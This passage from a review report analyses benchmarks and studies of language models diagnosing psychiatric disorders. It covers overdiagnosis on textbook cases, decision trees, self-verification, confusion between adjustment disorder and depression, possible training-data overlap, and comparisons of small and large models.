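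The second example is a 31-year-old woman who began to hear voices and speak nonsensically two weeks before admission, after treatment for a cough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed schizophrenia. MentalSeek-Dx diagnosed acute and transient psychotic disorder, because ICD-11 requires at least a month of symptoms for schizophrenia. The paper presents Claude's answer as the error. But the reference diagnosis printed with the record is schizophrenia, so under the benchmark's rule the error was MentalSeek-Dx's.

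MentalSeek-Dx's diagnosis is better supported clinically. Claude misjudged the duration, calling the symptoms persistent although they had lasted only two weeks. The printed label is therefore either a mistake in the figure or a questionable diagnosis. The example also fits poorly with the claim that Claude matched keywords without considering alternatives, because Claude's answer lists five alternatives and gives a reason against each.

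A training experiment gives the researchers' explanation better support. Qwen2.5 7B's disorder accuracy was 42.56% when they fine-tuned it without step-by-step reasoning, and 62.78% when they added worked reasoning that went from diagnostic group to candidate disorders to final diagnosis. But the worked reasoning also drew on ICD-11 definitions and criteria, so part of the gain may have come from learning those rules rather than the steps.

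### Why adjustment disorder becomes depression

*Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (Ozgun, Donatelli and colleagues, August 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated dialogues. One language model played a therapist, a client and a diagnostician. The therapist worked through a 23-question DSM-5 screening questionnaire, and the client answered according to a profile of one of ten disorders. The diagnostician read the transcript and five passages retrieved from the DSM-5, then named a disorder. The researchers repeated this 2,000 times with each of four models.

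| Client's disorder | Llama 4 Scout | Mistral Saba | QwQ-32B | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 88.0% | 91.9% | 94.4% | 98.5% |
| Panic disorder | 88.0% | 71.3% | 93.7% | 85.3% |
| Bipolar disorder | 45.9% | 87.0% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| Depression | 43.5% | 36.8% | 68.0% | 44.7% |
| Adjustment disorder | 2.8% | 2.8% | 40.3% | 1.0% |

Three models had F1 scores above 90% on PTSD, but only QwQ-32B also scored above 90% on panic disorder. Three models scored below 3% on adjustment disorder, which they mostly labelled as depression. That mistake also lowers the F1 score for depression. If the ten disorders were equally common and a model labelled every client with either condition, and nobody else, as depressed, its recall for depression would be 100% but its precision only 50%, giving an F1 score of 67%.

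Adjustment disorder is a reaction to an identifiable source of stress, such as a divorce or the loss of a job. Under the DSM-5, it begins within three months of the stressful event and ends within six months after the stress and its consequences are over. The diagnosis doesn't apply if the person meets the criteria for another mental disorder that would explain the reaction. Depression can follow a divorce too, so the divorce alone doesn't settle the diagnosis. Someone who meets the full criteria for depression is usually diagnosed with depression, while someone with only three of its nine symptoms may have adjustment disorder.

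The questionnaire collects little of this information. It has only two questions about depression itself, with separate ones about sleep and suicidal thoughts, so it can't establish whether someone has five of the nine symptoms. None of its 13 topics is a recent stressful event, so the transcript includes the divorce only if the client mentions it. Ozgun and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire lacks context and timing, and they suspect that human raters would struggle as well.

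Each model diagnosed clients it had simulated itself, so QwQ-32B may have reached 40% because its clients talked more about their circumstances, rather than because the other models missed evidence in their transcripts. Giving all four models the same transcripts would distinguish between these explanations.

The prompt also asked for a diagnosis without listing the ten permitted labels. In one example, which the researchers call an ideal explanation, QwQ cited three weeks of hallucinations and concluded "schizophreniform disorder". That label isn't among the ten, and it is clinically doubtful because the DSM-5 requires schizophreniform disorder to last at least a month. QwQ got the timing wrong even though it quoted the relevant criteria.

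### When a past episode decides

Bipolar disorder and depression are hard to separate for a similar reason, as in the invented note at the start of the report. One manic episode at any point in life is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder. Bipolar II disorder requires at least one hypomanic episode and one episode of major depression. Someone who seeks help while depressed may not mention a past manic or hypomanic episode, perhaps because it felt like being well.

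The screening questionnaire has two questions about mania, and both cover only the past two weeks. A person with bipolar disorder who is currently depressed could answer both truthfully and look exactly like a person with depression. The F1 scores above 95% for bipolar disorder are therefore surprising. They are likely so high because the prompt told each client to "always express the symptoms listed in your profile", so a bipolar client probably described manic symptoms as if they were current. Even then, the researchers report that models often confused the two disorders.

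A model in a real conversation could ask about earlier episodes, but asking the right questions is a separate skill. In *LingxiDiagBench*, a benchmark of Chinese psychiatric consultations, models often diagnosed less accurately when they had to run the consultation than when they received a finished one. Accuracy was 28.5% when they had to choose among 12 diagnoses. In *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (2026), leading reasoning models averaged about 31% accuracy on precise diagnoses in mental health conversations, and did worse as the conversations grew longer.

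### Cases with and without the deciding fact

With real records, it is hard to tell whether a model made a mistake or the record lacked information. *MENTALBENCH*, published in February 2026, instead uses synthetic cases with controlled content. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist helped turn the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into explicit rules. Three language models then used those rules to write 24,750 short cases, each with four possible answers.

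Some cases test a single disorder. All 22 models were less accurate when given a patient's everyday description that left out some symptoms than when given a complete clinical summary.

The other cases involve pairs of similar disorders. In 13,050 clear cases, the text includes the fact that separates the two, such as a past manic episode, and one answer is correct. In 6,525 ambiguous cases, the text leaves that fact out, and a model must select both disorders to be correct. Both kinds use the same prompt, which allows one or more answers.

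The table shows published average precision and recall for six models. The number of diagnoses per case is an estimate, calculated from those averages as recall times the number of correct answers, divided by precision.

| Model | Ambiguous: precision | Ambiguous: recall | Ambiguous: diagnoses per case | Clear: precision | Clear: recall | Clear: diagnoses per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
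| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.9 |

Each model gave almost the same number of diagnoses whether the case had one correct answer or two. Claude usually named one disorder, while Gemma usually named two. Their opposite strengths on the two kinds of case therefore mostly reflect how many diagnoses each tends to give, with little adjustment for the missing fact. When the prompt stated that only one answer was correct, all the models tested did much better on the cases with one correct answer, so they could often identify the disorder that fitted best.

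The clear cases included the deciding fact by design, so the remaining confusion is more plausibly due to the models. They confused major depression with adjustment disorder and with bipolar disorder. They also often failed to identify persistent depressive disorder, a diagnosis that depends on how long the low mood has lasted. Another cluster of errors involved schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder with psychotic symptoms. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the psychosis and the mood episodes occurred at the same time.

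The ambiguous cases are weaker evidence against the models because the question is unclear. "Select both" could mean that the patient has both disorders or that either is possible. Under the DSM-5, a patient can't have major depression and bipolar I disorder at once, and the same depressive symptoms can't count as both major depression and adjustment disorder. Choosing only one disorder is therefore reasonable if the instruction is asking for the patient's actual diagnoses.

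The language models that wrote these cases had instructions to leave out definitive evidence for either disorder, yet the answer key counts both as correct. When the two experts rated a sample of cases, they gave the ambiguous ones their lowest marks for diagnostic validity, 4.2 and 4.0 out of 5. The best clinical answer would be "One of these two, but I need to know about past episodes," which the format doesn't allow.

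### Therapy sessions labelled by their main concern

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Underperform on Classifying Anxiety and Depression Using Therapy Conversations*, used transcripts of 3,503 real therapy sessions instead of written cases. They trained several models on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the rest. Each session could be labeled with anxiety, depression, both or neither, and a prediction counted as accurate only if it was right about both conditions.

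The traditional method was a support vector machine (SVM), which learned a boundary between classes from word counts and dictionary-based emotion scores. The "boosted" model in the table split each transcript into pieces and combined the results.

| Trained model | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.549 | 0.485 | 0.705 |
| BERT | 0.503 | 0.508 | 0.694 |
| RoBERTa | 0.561 | 0.517 | 0.713 |
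| Boosted RoBERTa | 0.566 | 0.542 | 0.756 |
| Longformer | 0.549 | 0.565 | 0.681 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | 0.483 | 0.507 |

Boosted RoBERTa beat the SVM on all three measures, but its lead in accuracy was only about 12 of 701 sessions, so the language models had no clear advantage. Mistral 7B, the only large decoder-only model that the researchers trained, performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.507. Its other scores are consistent with answering "yes" to both labels for nearly every session, in which case its accuracy would equal the share of sessions with both labels, 8.7%.

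On that reading, each label applied to about 32% of sessions, because a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*) for a label with prevalence *p*, and the F1 here was 0.483. Roughly 45% of sessions would then have had neither label, so always answering "neither" would have scored about 0.45. The best trained model scored only about 12 percentage points above that baseline.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o zero-shot on 200 transcripts. Both were less accurate than most of the trained models. They dropped GPT-4 because it sometimes returned "positive" and "negative" for the same condition or repeated the transcript. The abstract describes limits "as of 2026", but all three GPT versions date from the first half of 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

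The labels may explain much of the poor performance, because they record the main concern of the session and aren't independently confirmed diagnoses. A client with depression might spend an hour on a failing marriage, and the session would then get a different label. When the researchers examined 100 errors, they found many sessions with everyday conversation or discussion of other people's problems.

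They had also deleted words such as "anxiety" and "depression" from the transcripts so that the models couldn't find the answer there. This makes the test stricter but also removes clients' own statements about their condition. Sun, Ma and colleagues suggest running the models with and without these words to measure the effect. They also propose having clinicians classify the same transcripts, which would show how much of the answer the text contains.

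## Textbook cases: more wrong diagnoses than right ones

Textbook cases usually include the facts that settle a diagnosis, which therapy transcripts often lack. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read such cases and list the patients' diagnoses. The model found most of the right diagnoses but gave about three wrong ones for every two right ones. When it had to follow decision trees written by experts, it gave about two thirds fewer wrong diagnoses.

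The cases came from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a teaching book based on the revised text of the DSM-5. Each case describes a patient over several paragraphs, and its author names the diagnoses separately. According to *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers divided 93 cases into one set for refining the prompts and another for the final test. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all of which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models.

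GPT-4o did best of the three. When asked directly, it had a recall of 76.7% and a precision of 40.4%, so about 60 of every 100 diagnoses it gave were wrong:

wrong diagnoses per right one = (1 − precision) / precision = 0.596 / 0.404 = 1.48

The last four columns of the table are calculated from the published recall and precision. The counts are for a set of cases that together have 100 correct diagnoses.

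| GPT-4o | Recall | Precision | F1 | Found | Missed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 76.7% | 40.4% | 0.53 | 77 | 23 | 113 |
| With decision trees | 70.9% | 65.3% | 0.68 | 71 | 29 | 38 |

The trees removed about 75 wrong diagnoses and 6 right ones. These counts are approximate because they would shift somewhat if the researchers averaged precision and recall case by case.

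### How the decision trees work

The trees came from the DSM-5-TR Handbook of Differential Diagnosis, which has separate trees for many presenting problems, such as insomnia, memory loss or self-injury. Sarma and colleagues turned the trees into yes-or-no questions. The model answered each question based on the case, and its answers determined which question came next and which diagnosis the system reached.

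In an invented case, a man's wife left him six weeks ago. Since then he has felt low nearly every day, lost interest in his friends, slept badly, eaten little, felt exhausted and been unable to concentrate at work. He worries about the divorce, takes no drugs or medicines, is physically healthy and has never had a period of elated mood. A model asked directly might list major depressive disorder, adjustment disorder, generalized anxiety disorder and insomnia disorder. If only depression is correct, the answer has 100% recall and 25% precision.

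A simplified tree for low mood would go as follows:

1. Does a drug, a medicine or a physical illness explain the symptoms? No, so continue.
2. Has he ever had a manic or hypomanic episode? No, so continue.
3. Has he had at least five of the nine symptoms of depression during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest? Yes, he has six.
4. Do the symptoms cause serious distress or interfere with his life? Yes, so the diagnosis is major depressive disorder.

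The tree considers adjustment disorder only if the answer to question 3 is "no", so the model never gets the chance to add it.

The same strictness can make a tree miss a correct diagnosis. If the case mentioned only four of the man's symptoms, the answer to question 3 would be "no" and the tree would move on to adjustment disorder, even if he had six. A psychiatrist reading the case might still suspect depression. Mistakes also accumulate from one question to the next. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time.

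Some early mistakes came from the wording of the questions. Dolan reports that the models confused substance use with the side effects of medicines and misread "ego-dystonic", a term for thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them. The researchers rewrote the questions until the models interpreted them correctly. The method therefore needs experts and a set of cases for refining the questions, even though the prompt contains no labelled examples. A model that tends to favour "yes" or "no", as in the interview study, could also send many patients down the same wrong branch.

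Human therapists show a similar trade-off. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* (2016), therapists diagnosed written cases either with a checklist or by open judgement. For a case of generalized anxiety disorder, the odds of adding a false extra diagnosis, relative to getting the case right, were about five times as high with open judgement as with a checklist. For a case of depression, the odds were 2.6 times as high, but therapists using checklists were far more likely to give no diagnosis.

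### Reasoning models and a second check

The same group then tested whether newer models could avoid overdiagnosis without the trees. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026) used 106 cases from the same book, with 163 correct diagnoses in total. It tested four models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-pro, a reasoning model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model.

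The basic prompt asked for a list of the diagnoses that applied. In the self-verification version, the model then checked its diagnoses in pairs to determine whether the patient needed both or whether one was better explained by the other. This step could remove diagnoses but not add missed ones, and it left an answer with a single diagnosis unchanged, even if that diagnosis was wrong.

The table gives the published counts, with F1 calculated from them.

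| Model | Self-verification | Diagnoses given | Right | Wrong | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 257 | 124 | 133 | 39 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 200 | 121 | 79 | 42 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 233 | 125 | 108 | 38 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 192 | 120 | 72 | 43 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 213 | 127 | 86 | 36 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 188 | 121 | 67 | 42 | 0.69 |
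| o3-pro | No | 183 | 135 | 48 | 28 | 0.78 |
| o3-pro | Yes | 166 | 126 | 40 | 37 | 0.77 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash with the basic prompt still gave more wrong diagnoses than right ones. Even without self-verification, o3-pro gave about one wrong diagnosis for every three right ones. That ratio is better than GPT-4o's with decision trees, although the two studies didn't test exactly the same cases.

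Reasoning models and self-verification each significantly improved precision, but neither significantly changed recall, so they mainly reduced extra diagnoses. Missed diagnoses depended mostly on the case, as some cases were hard for every model.

The reasoning models' advantage may not come from reasoning alone. GPT-4.1 and o3-pro are different models, as are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, so their underlying ability may differ too. Comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and off would have better isolated the effect of reasoning.

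Self-verification also seems to help less as the first answer gets better. It removed 54 wrong diagnoses and 3 right ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 36 and 5 for GPT-4.1, 19 and 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 8 and 9 for o3-pro. Sarma names o3-pro with self-verification as the best combination because it had the highest precision, but by these counts self-verification brought o3-pro no overall gain. Sarma found no significant difference in how much self-verification helped the two types of model, but notes that the study may have been too small to detect one.

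### Clinical scales didn't have the same effect

Lin, Rasool and colleagues (2025), in *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification*, tested whether standard clinical questionnaires, like decision trees, might help chatbots diagnose. They used transcripts instead of textbook cases. One dataset contained interviews with 56 patients with depression or related conditions and 133 controls. The chatbots either diagnosed each person directly or rated them on the Burns Depression Checklist, and the researchers applied the checklist's usual cutoff to those ratings.

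With the checklist, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.623 to 0.709, but its F1 fell from 0.346 to 0.08. Labeling everyone healthy would have given an accuracy of 0.704, so GPT-4o was apparently labeling almost everyone healthy. The published recall of 0.429 can't be right, because with the published specificity of 1 it would give an F1 of 0.60. A recall of 0.043 would give the reported 0.08, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point.

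GPT-4o's ratings suggest that it wasn't using the transcripts. In all five rounds with the checklist, the ratings followed artificial patterns, such as 3, 2, 1, 0 repeated from one person to the next. The researchers had given the chatbots the whole dataset in a single file, which they acknowledge may have prevented the models from processing it properly. The transcripts also lacked the information needed to rate many of the checklist items.

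The clearest improvement came in a dataset on aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain damage. A clinical scale raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 0.508 to 0.661, but labelling everyone as aphasic would have scored 0.670, so the experiment is weak evidence about clinical scales in general. A fair test would have the model assess one person at a time, using a text that answers the scale's questions.

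### Tests that count only the main diagnosis

Whether a study finds overdiagnosis also depends on what it scores. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models* (Fong, Carollo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5.1 on 46 real psychiatric cases, 43 of them in Italian. Each case was presented as a narrative and as an outline, with three different prompts, and every combination was run three times. Two psychologists scored the main diagnosis 1 if right, 0.5 if closely related to the reference diagnosis and 0 if wrong. For example, brief psychotic disorder scored 0.5 when the reference diagnosis was schizophrenia.

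GPT-3.5 scored 0.79 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.90, averaged over the six combinations of format and prompt. The choice of prompt made a small difference for GPT-3.5, which did best when simply asked for a diagnosis with reasons. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.1 was probably better, but the reported statistics make this look more certain than it is. The degrees of freedom for the main comparison correspond to 828 pairs of answers, so the test treated 18 answers about the same patient as if they were about 18 different patients.

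The researchers scored only the main diagnosis, even though one prompt asked for several ranked possibilities. If GPT-5.1 named the right disorder first and added three wrong ones, it still scored 1. The high score therefore doesn't show that newer models have stopped overdiagnosing. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (2026), a review that included seven studies of written cases, found that models generally performed well on them. But a model can score well on the main diagnosis and still overdiagnose in the way Sarma and colleagues measured.

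### Why real patients are probably harder

Like the hospital notes, a textbook case contains facts that a clinician has already picked out. *MENTALBENCH* gives some idea of how much this helps. In that study, 20 of the 22 models did worse on everyday self-reports than on complete clinical summaries. Accuracy fell from 94% to 90% for GPT-5.1 and from 92% to 81% for Llama 3.1 70B. The other two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, did better on the self-reports. The self-reports were still fairly tidy, because language models wrote them from a list of symptoms.

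Only one of the 106 casebook patients in the reasoning study had no diagnosis, and every model gave that patient at least one. The prompt practically forced this mistake, because it stated that the case described a patient with "one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses". The study therefore can't show how often the models would diagnose healthy people.

Including people without any disorder could lower precision sharply. If the sample had 106 more people, none with a disorder, and o3-pro gave each of them one diagnosis, it would be right in 135 of 289 diagnoses instead of 135 of 183, and its precision would fall from 0.74 to 0.47. The precision of a model that left most of these people undiagnosed would fall much less.

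Sarma also designed the scoring to give the models the best chance of matching the correct diagnosis, and it counted the different forms of dementia and milder cognitive decline as one diagnosis. In comments to Dolan about the decision-tree study, Sarma called diagnosing written cases "a much easier task than real-world diagnosis" and expected much worse performance with real patients.

### Whether the models had seen the book

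The casebook was published before OpenAI and Google released the four models in the reasoning study, so the models may have been trained on its text. It is also well known, and *PsychiatryBench* (2025), which tests language models on psychiatric tasks, lists it among psychiatry's authoritative sources.

Sarma checked for memorisation by showing each model a case up to the third sentence, then up to the halfway point, and asking each time for the exact next two or three sentences. No model reproduced a single sentence. Average scores on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts' wording matches in the same order, were between 0.11 and 0.15, where 1 means identical wording.

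This is good evidence that the models couldn't recite the cases, but they may still have learned from them. The prompt allowed a model to write a plausible continuation if it didn't recognise the text. A model could also have learned the link between an unusual story and its diagnosis without retaining the wording, perhaps from a summary or a student's notes. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (2026) notes that in a similar completion test, a match strongly indicates memorisation, but the absence of a match doesn't prove that the model never saw the text.

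Overlap between test questions and training data can raise scores. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (2025) estimated that about 25% of a set of public medical questions were in MedGemma 27B's training data and about 12% were in Llama 3.3 70B's. On a subset of 200 questions that showed no sign of overlap, both models' accuracy was noticeably lower, but their reasoning scores hardly changed.

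A stronger test would compare cases published before a model's training ended with cases published afterwards. This comparison is impossible if all the cases are old, a limitation that *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* (2026) acknowledges for its own textbook cases. Researchers could instead change a decisive fact in an old case, for example by shortening six weeks of symptoms to six days, and see whether the model's diagnosis changes. A model that relied on memory would tend to repeat the original diagnosis.

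Training overlap makes the high recall figures less trustworthy, but it does not explain overdiagnosis well, because a model that had memorized the book's answers would be unlikely to add wrong ones. Overlap is a more serious concern when comparing generations of models. *PsychiatryBench* reports average gains of more than 10 percentage points across successive generations, with GPT-5 reaching 84.5%, but newer models may have been trained on more of the relevant textbooks as well as being more capable.

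### When a long list is justified

Doctors list several possible diagnoses on purpose, so a model that does the same may not be overdiagnosing. This list, called a differential diagnosis, is meant to ensure that nobody overlooks the right disorder. In *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes* (2023), GPT-4 listed ten candidates for each of 52 general medicine cases. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 83% of cases and at the top in 60%, compared with 75% and 50% for physicians. Only about 8% of the candidates were correct (43 of roughly 520), but it would be unreasonable to call the rest misdiagnoses.

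That defence works when the user has asked for possibilities and someone will investigate them before acting. The order of the list also matters, because a clinician with time to check two disorders gains little if the right one is ninth on it.

The models in the casebook studies were supposed to give only definite diagnoses. The basic prompt in the reasoning study included the instruction "Do not include any incorrect, inappropriate, or candidate diagnoses," and Sarma describes this approach as carried over from the decision-tree study. A person who asked a chatbot the same question would reasonably assume they had every disorder on the list. If the list included bipolar disorder by mistake, they might worry for months or ask for the wrong treatment.

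A good differential diagnosis should also get shorter as the evidence improves, but those from the models in *MENTALBENCH* barely did. In the cases about pairs of similar disorders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose exactly the right set in 75% of the clear cases, where one disorder was correct, but in only 15% of the ambiguous ones, where both were. Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite pattern, choosing the right set in 9% of the clear cases and 53% of the ambiguous ones.

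Allowing only one diagnosis per case would be a crude solution, because about 40% of the casebook patients had more than one. A perfect model limited to one answer per case would have found only 105 of the 163 diagnoses, a recall of 64%. A better prompt would ask for two lists, one of disorders that the case establishes and one of disorders that still need ruling out. Researchers could then measure precision on the first list and check whether the two lists together contain every correct diagnosis. For the man whose wife had left him, major depressive disorder would go on the first list. If the case didn't mention whether he had ever been manic, bipolar disorder would go on the second, along with the question that would settle it.

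## Small open models against large API models on the same tasks

Most of the best results so far came from API models rather than the small open-weight models that a clinic can run privately. In *Beyond Scale*, Jia, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 beat every small model on all six zero-shot tasks. They concluded that small models are comparable to GPT-4 at understanding mental health text, which is a stronger claim than their scores support. Small and large models had close average scores only because the other two large models were weak.

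The researchers compared five small models, each with roughly two to four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with GPT-4, FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and Alpaca (7 billion). The texts came mainly from Reddit. In four tasks, the models answered a yes-or-no question about stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or suicide risk. In the other two, they graded depression on four levels and suicide risk on five.

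The table averages the published macro-F1 scores over each kind of task.

| Model | Four yes/no tasks | Two graded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.598 | 0.275 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.613 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.623 | 0.305 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.650 | 0.330 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.688 | 0.370 |
| Average of the small models | 0.634 | 0.315 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.580 | 0.255 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.603 | 0.285 |
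| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.440 |
| Average of the large models | 0.646 | 0.327 |
| Guessing, according to the paper | 0.500 | 0.225 |

The abstract gives the yes/no averages as 0.64 for small models and 0.66 for large ones, but those figures match the averages for the stress task alone. Over all four tasks, the averages are 0.63 and 0.65.

The paper also describes the drop from yes/no to graded tasks as "over 30%" in the abstract and as approximately 50% in the text. Both are right, because each group's score fell by 0.32, which is 32 points on a 100-point scale and about half of the starting score.

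Most of the equal drop would occur even in a model that ignored the text, because the guessing baseline also falls, by 0.275. The baseline doesn't explain all of the drop, since the small models' lead over guessing shrank from 0.13 to 0.09. GPT-4's lead over the small models stayed at about 0.12 on both kinds of task. Jia and colleagues take the equal drop as a sign that grading severity is hard for models of any size.

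### One strong model and two weak ones

Alpaca and FLAN-T5 together averaged 0.59 on the yes/no tasks, below the small models. If GPT-4 had been the only large model in the comparison, the small models would have trailed by 12 points, and the best of them, Phi-3.5 Mini, by 7.

FLAN-T5, Alpaca and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 are not good stand-ins for today's large models. FLAN-T5 dates from 2022 and Alpaca is a 2023 adaptation of Meta's first Llama model, whereas most of the small models date from 2024. The table most clearly shows progress between generations, with models of three or four billion parameters overtaking an older one with 11 billion.

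Jia and colleagues took the large models' scores from *Mental-LLM* (2023), an earlier study of the same six tasks, instead of running the models themselves, so differences in prompts may have affected the comparison. A later review, *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, gives the main results of *Mental-LLM* in balanced accuracy, while Jia and colleagues label their table macro-F1. If any of the scores they took are balanced accuracies, the table mixes two measures that can differ considerably when one class dominates, as in the depression severity test, where 72% of posts have the lowest grade.

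The researchers then gave Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3.5 Mini up to four worked examples per label on three of the tasks. Phi-3 Mini's F1 for stress rose from 0.66 to 0.81, just above GPT-4's 0.78. With 715 test posts, a three-point lead could easily be chance. The two Phi models gained 3 to 5 points on yes/no depression and 1 to 3 on depression severity. (The paper prints these gains as percentages, but they are F1 points.)

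The table in Jia and colleagues' paper doesn't support their conclusion that worked examples help small models more than large ones. The largest gain was 19.7 points on depression severity, by Alpaca, a large model. On average, the Phi models gained 6 points, the two older large models gained 7, and GPT-4 gained about 1. The paper's text also contradicts the table in places. For example, the text gives Alpaca's gain on yes/no depression as 10.2 points, but the table gives 0.7.

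### Varying the size within one family

Comparing models from one family at several sizes gives better evidence about the effect of size. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 open-weight models could identify people at clinical high risk of psychosis from the first half hour of specialist interviews. People at clinical high risk have mild or brief symptoms that can precede a first episode. The models rated each symptom, and a fixed rule turned the ratings into a yes or no on high-risk status for each of 556 visits.

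The table shows the four Llama models, all from 2024. Balanced accuracy and the last row are calculated from the published scores, which imply that about 63% of visits were positive.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
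| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Always "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The two smallest models were barely better than chance. Larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, did better almost entirely because they correctly classified more of the people who weren't at risk. F1 scores don't reflect most of this improvement. The 3B model scored only eight points lower than the 70B model, although it flagged nearly everyone as at risk.

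Accuracy didn't depend only on size. Gemma 3n E4B, which the paper counts as a 4B model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.70, higher than the 8B Llama's. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a medical model of similar size, scored 0.50.

### Where larger open models stop improving

Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to much larger models in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*. They used recorded interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. Eleven models estimated each person's total on the PTSD Checklist, a questionnaire the participants had filled in themselves. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the estimates rise exactly in line with the questionnaire totals, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The error is the average distance between estimate and total, in points.

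| Model, zero-shot | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.316 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.426 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.426 | 13.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.366 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 0.368 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.331 | 13.7 |
| o3-mini | 0.383 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 | 0.441 | 7.9 |
| Trained RoBERTa model | 0.421 | 8.0 |

The open-weight models stopped improving beyond 70 billion parameters, while OpenAI's closed models improved with each generation. Kaliosis and colleagues suggest that the usual gains from scale may not hold for clinical estimates of this kind. The evidence for a general ceiling is weak, because only the Llama models are comparable with each other. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS are newer than Llama 3.1 but did worse than its 70B version, so newer models don't always do better.

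GPT-5's lead over the 70B Llama is also small. Their correlations differ by 0.015, and with this many participants each has a margin of error of about 0.04. Changing the prompt made a bigger difference. In the main comparison, the models rated four groups of symptoms and the researchers added up the ratings. When the researchers instead asked the 70B Llama for a single total and described the study's participants in the prompt, its correlation rose to 0.470. GPT-5 might have improved with the same change.

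GPT-5 had the smaller average error, but most of its advantage came from how the models' estimates were scaled. After the researchers stretched and shifted the estimates to match the spread of real totals, the error was 8.3 points for the 70B Llama and 8.5 for GPT-5. This correction requires knowing how scores are distributed in the group, which a clinic could learn from its own past questionnaires.

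Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made a far larger difference. Without it, the 70B Llama's correlation was 0.147, less than half that of the instruction-tuned 8B model. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested 41 open-weight models on a task outside psychiatry, also found that instruction tuning can outweigh a moderate increase in size.

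On a subset of 187 interviews, the 70B Llama (0.53) and GPT-5 (0.59) both matched the questionnaire better than two expert raters did (0.44). This doesn't mean either model is better at diagnosis than the experts, who agreed almost perfectly with each other and so were consistently measuring something different from what people reported about themselves.

### Harder tasks and other languages

In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) had 49 models and eight clinicians classify 400 statements as expressing suicidal thoughts or not. They placed the statements at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Larger and newer models did better, but every model family got worse as more conversation came before the statement. The clinicians' mean F1 was 0.86 both with no preceding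 conversation and after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored the clinicians at 200 turns.

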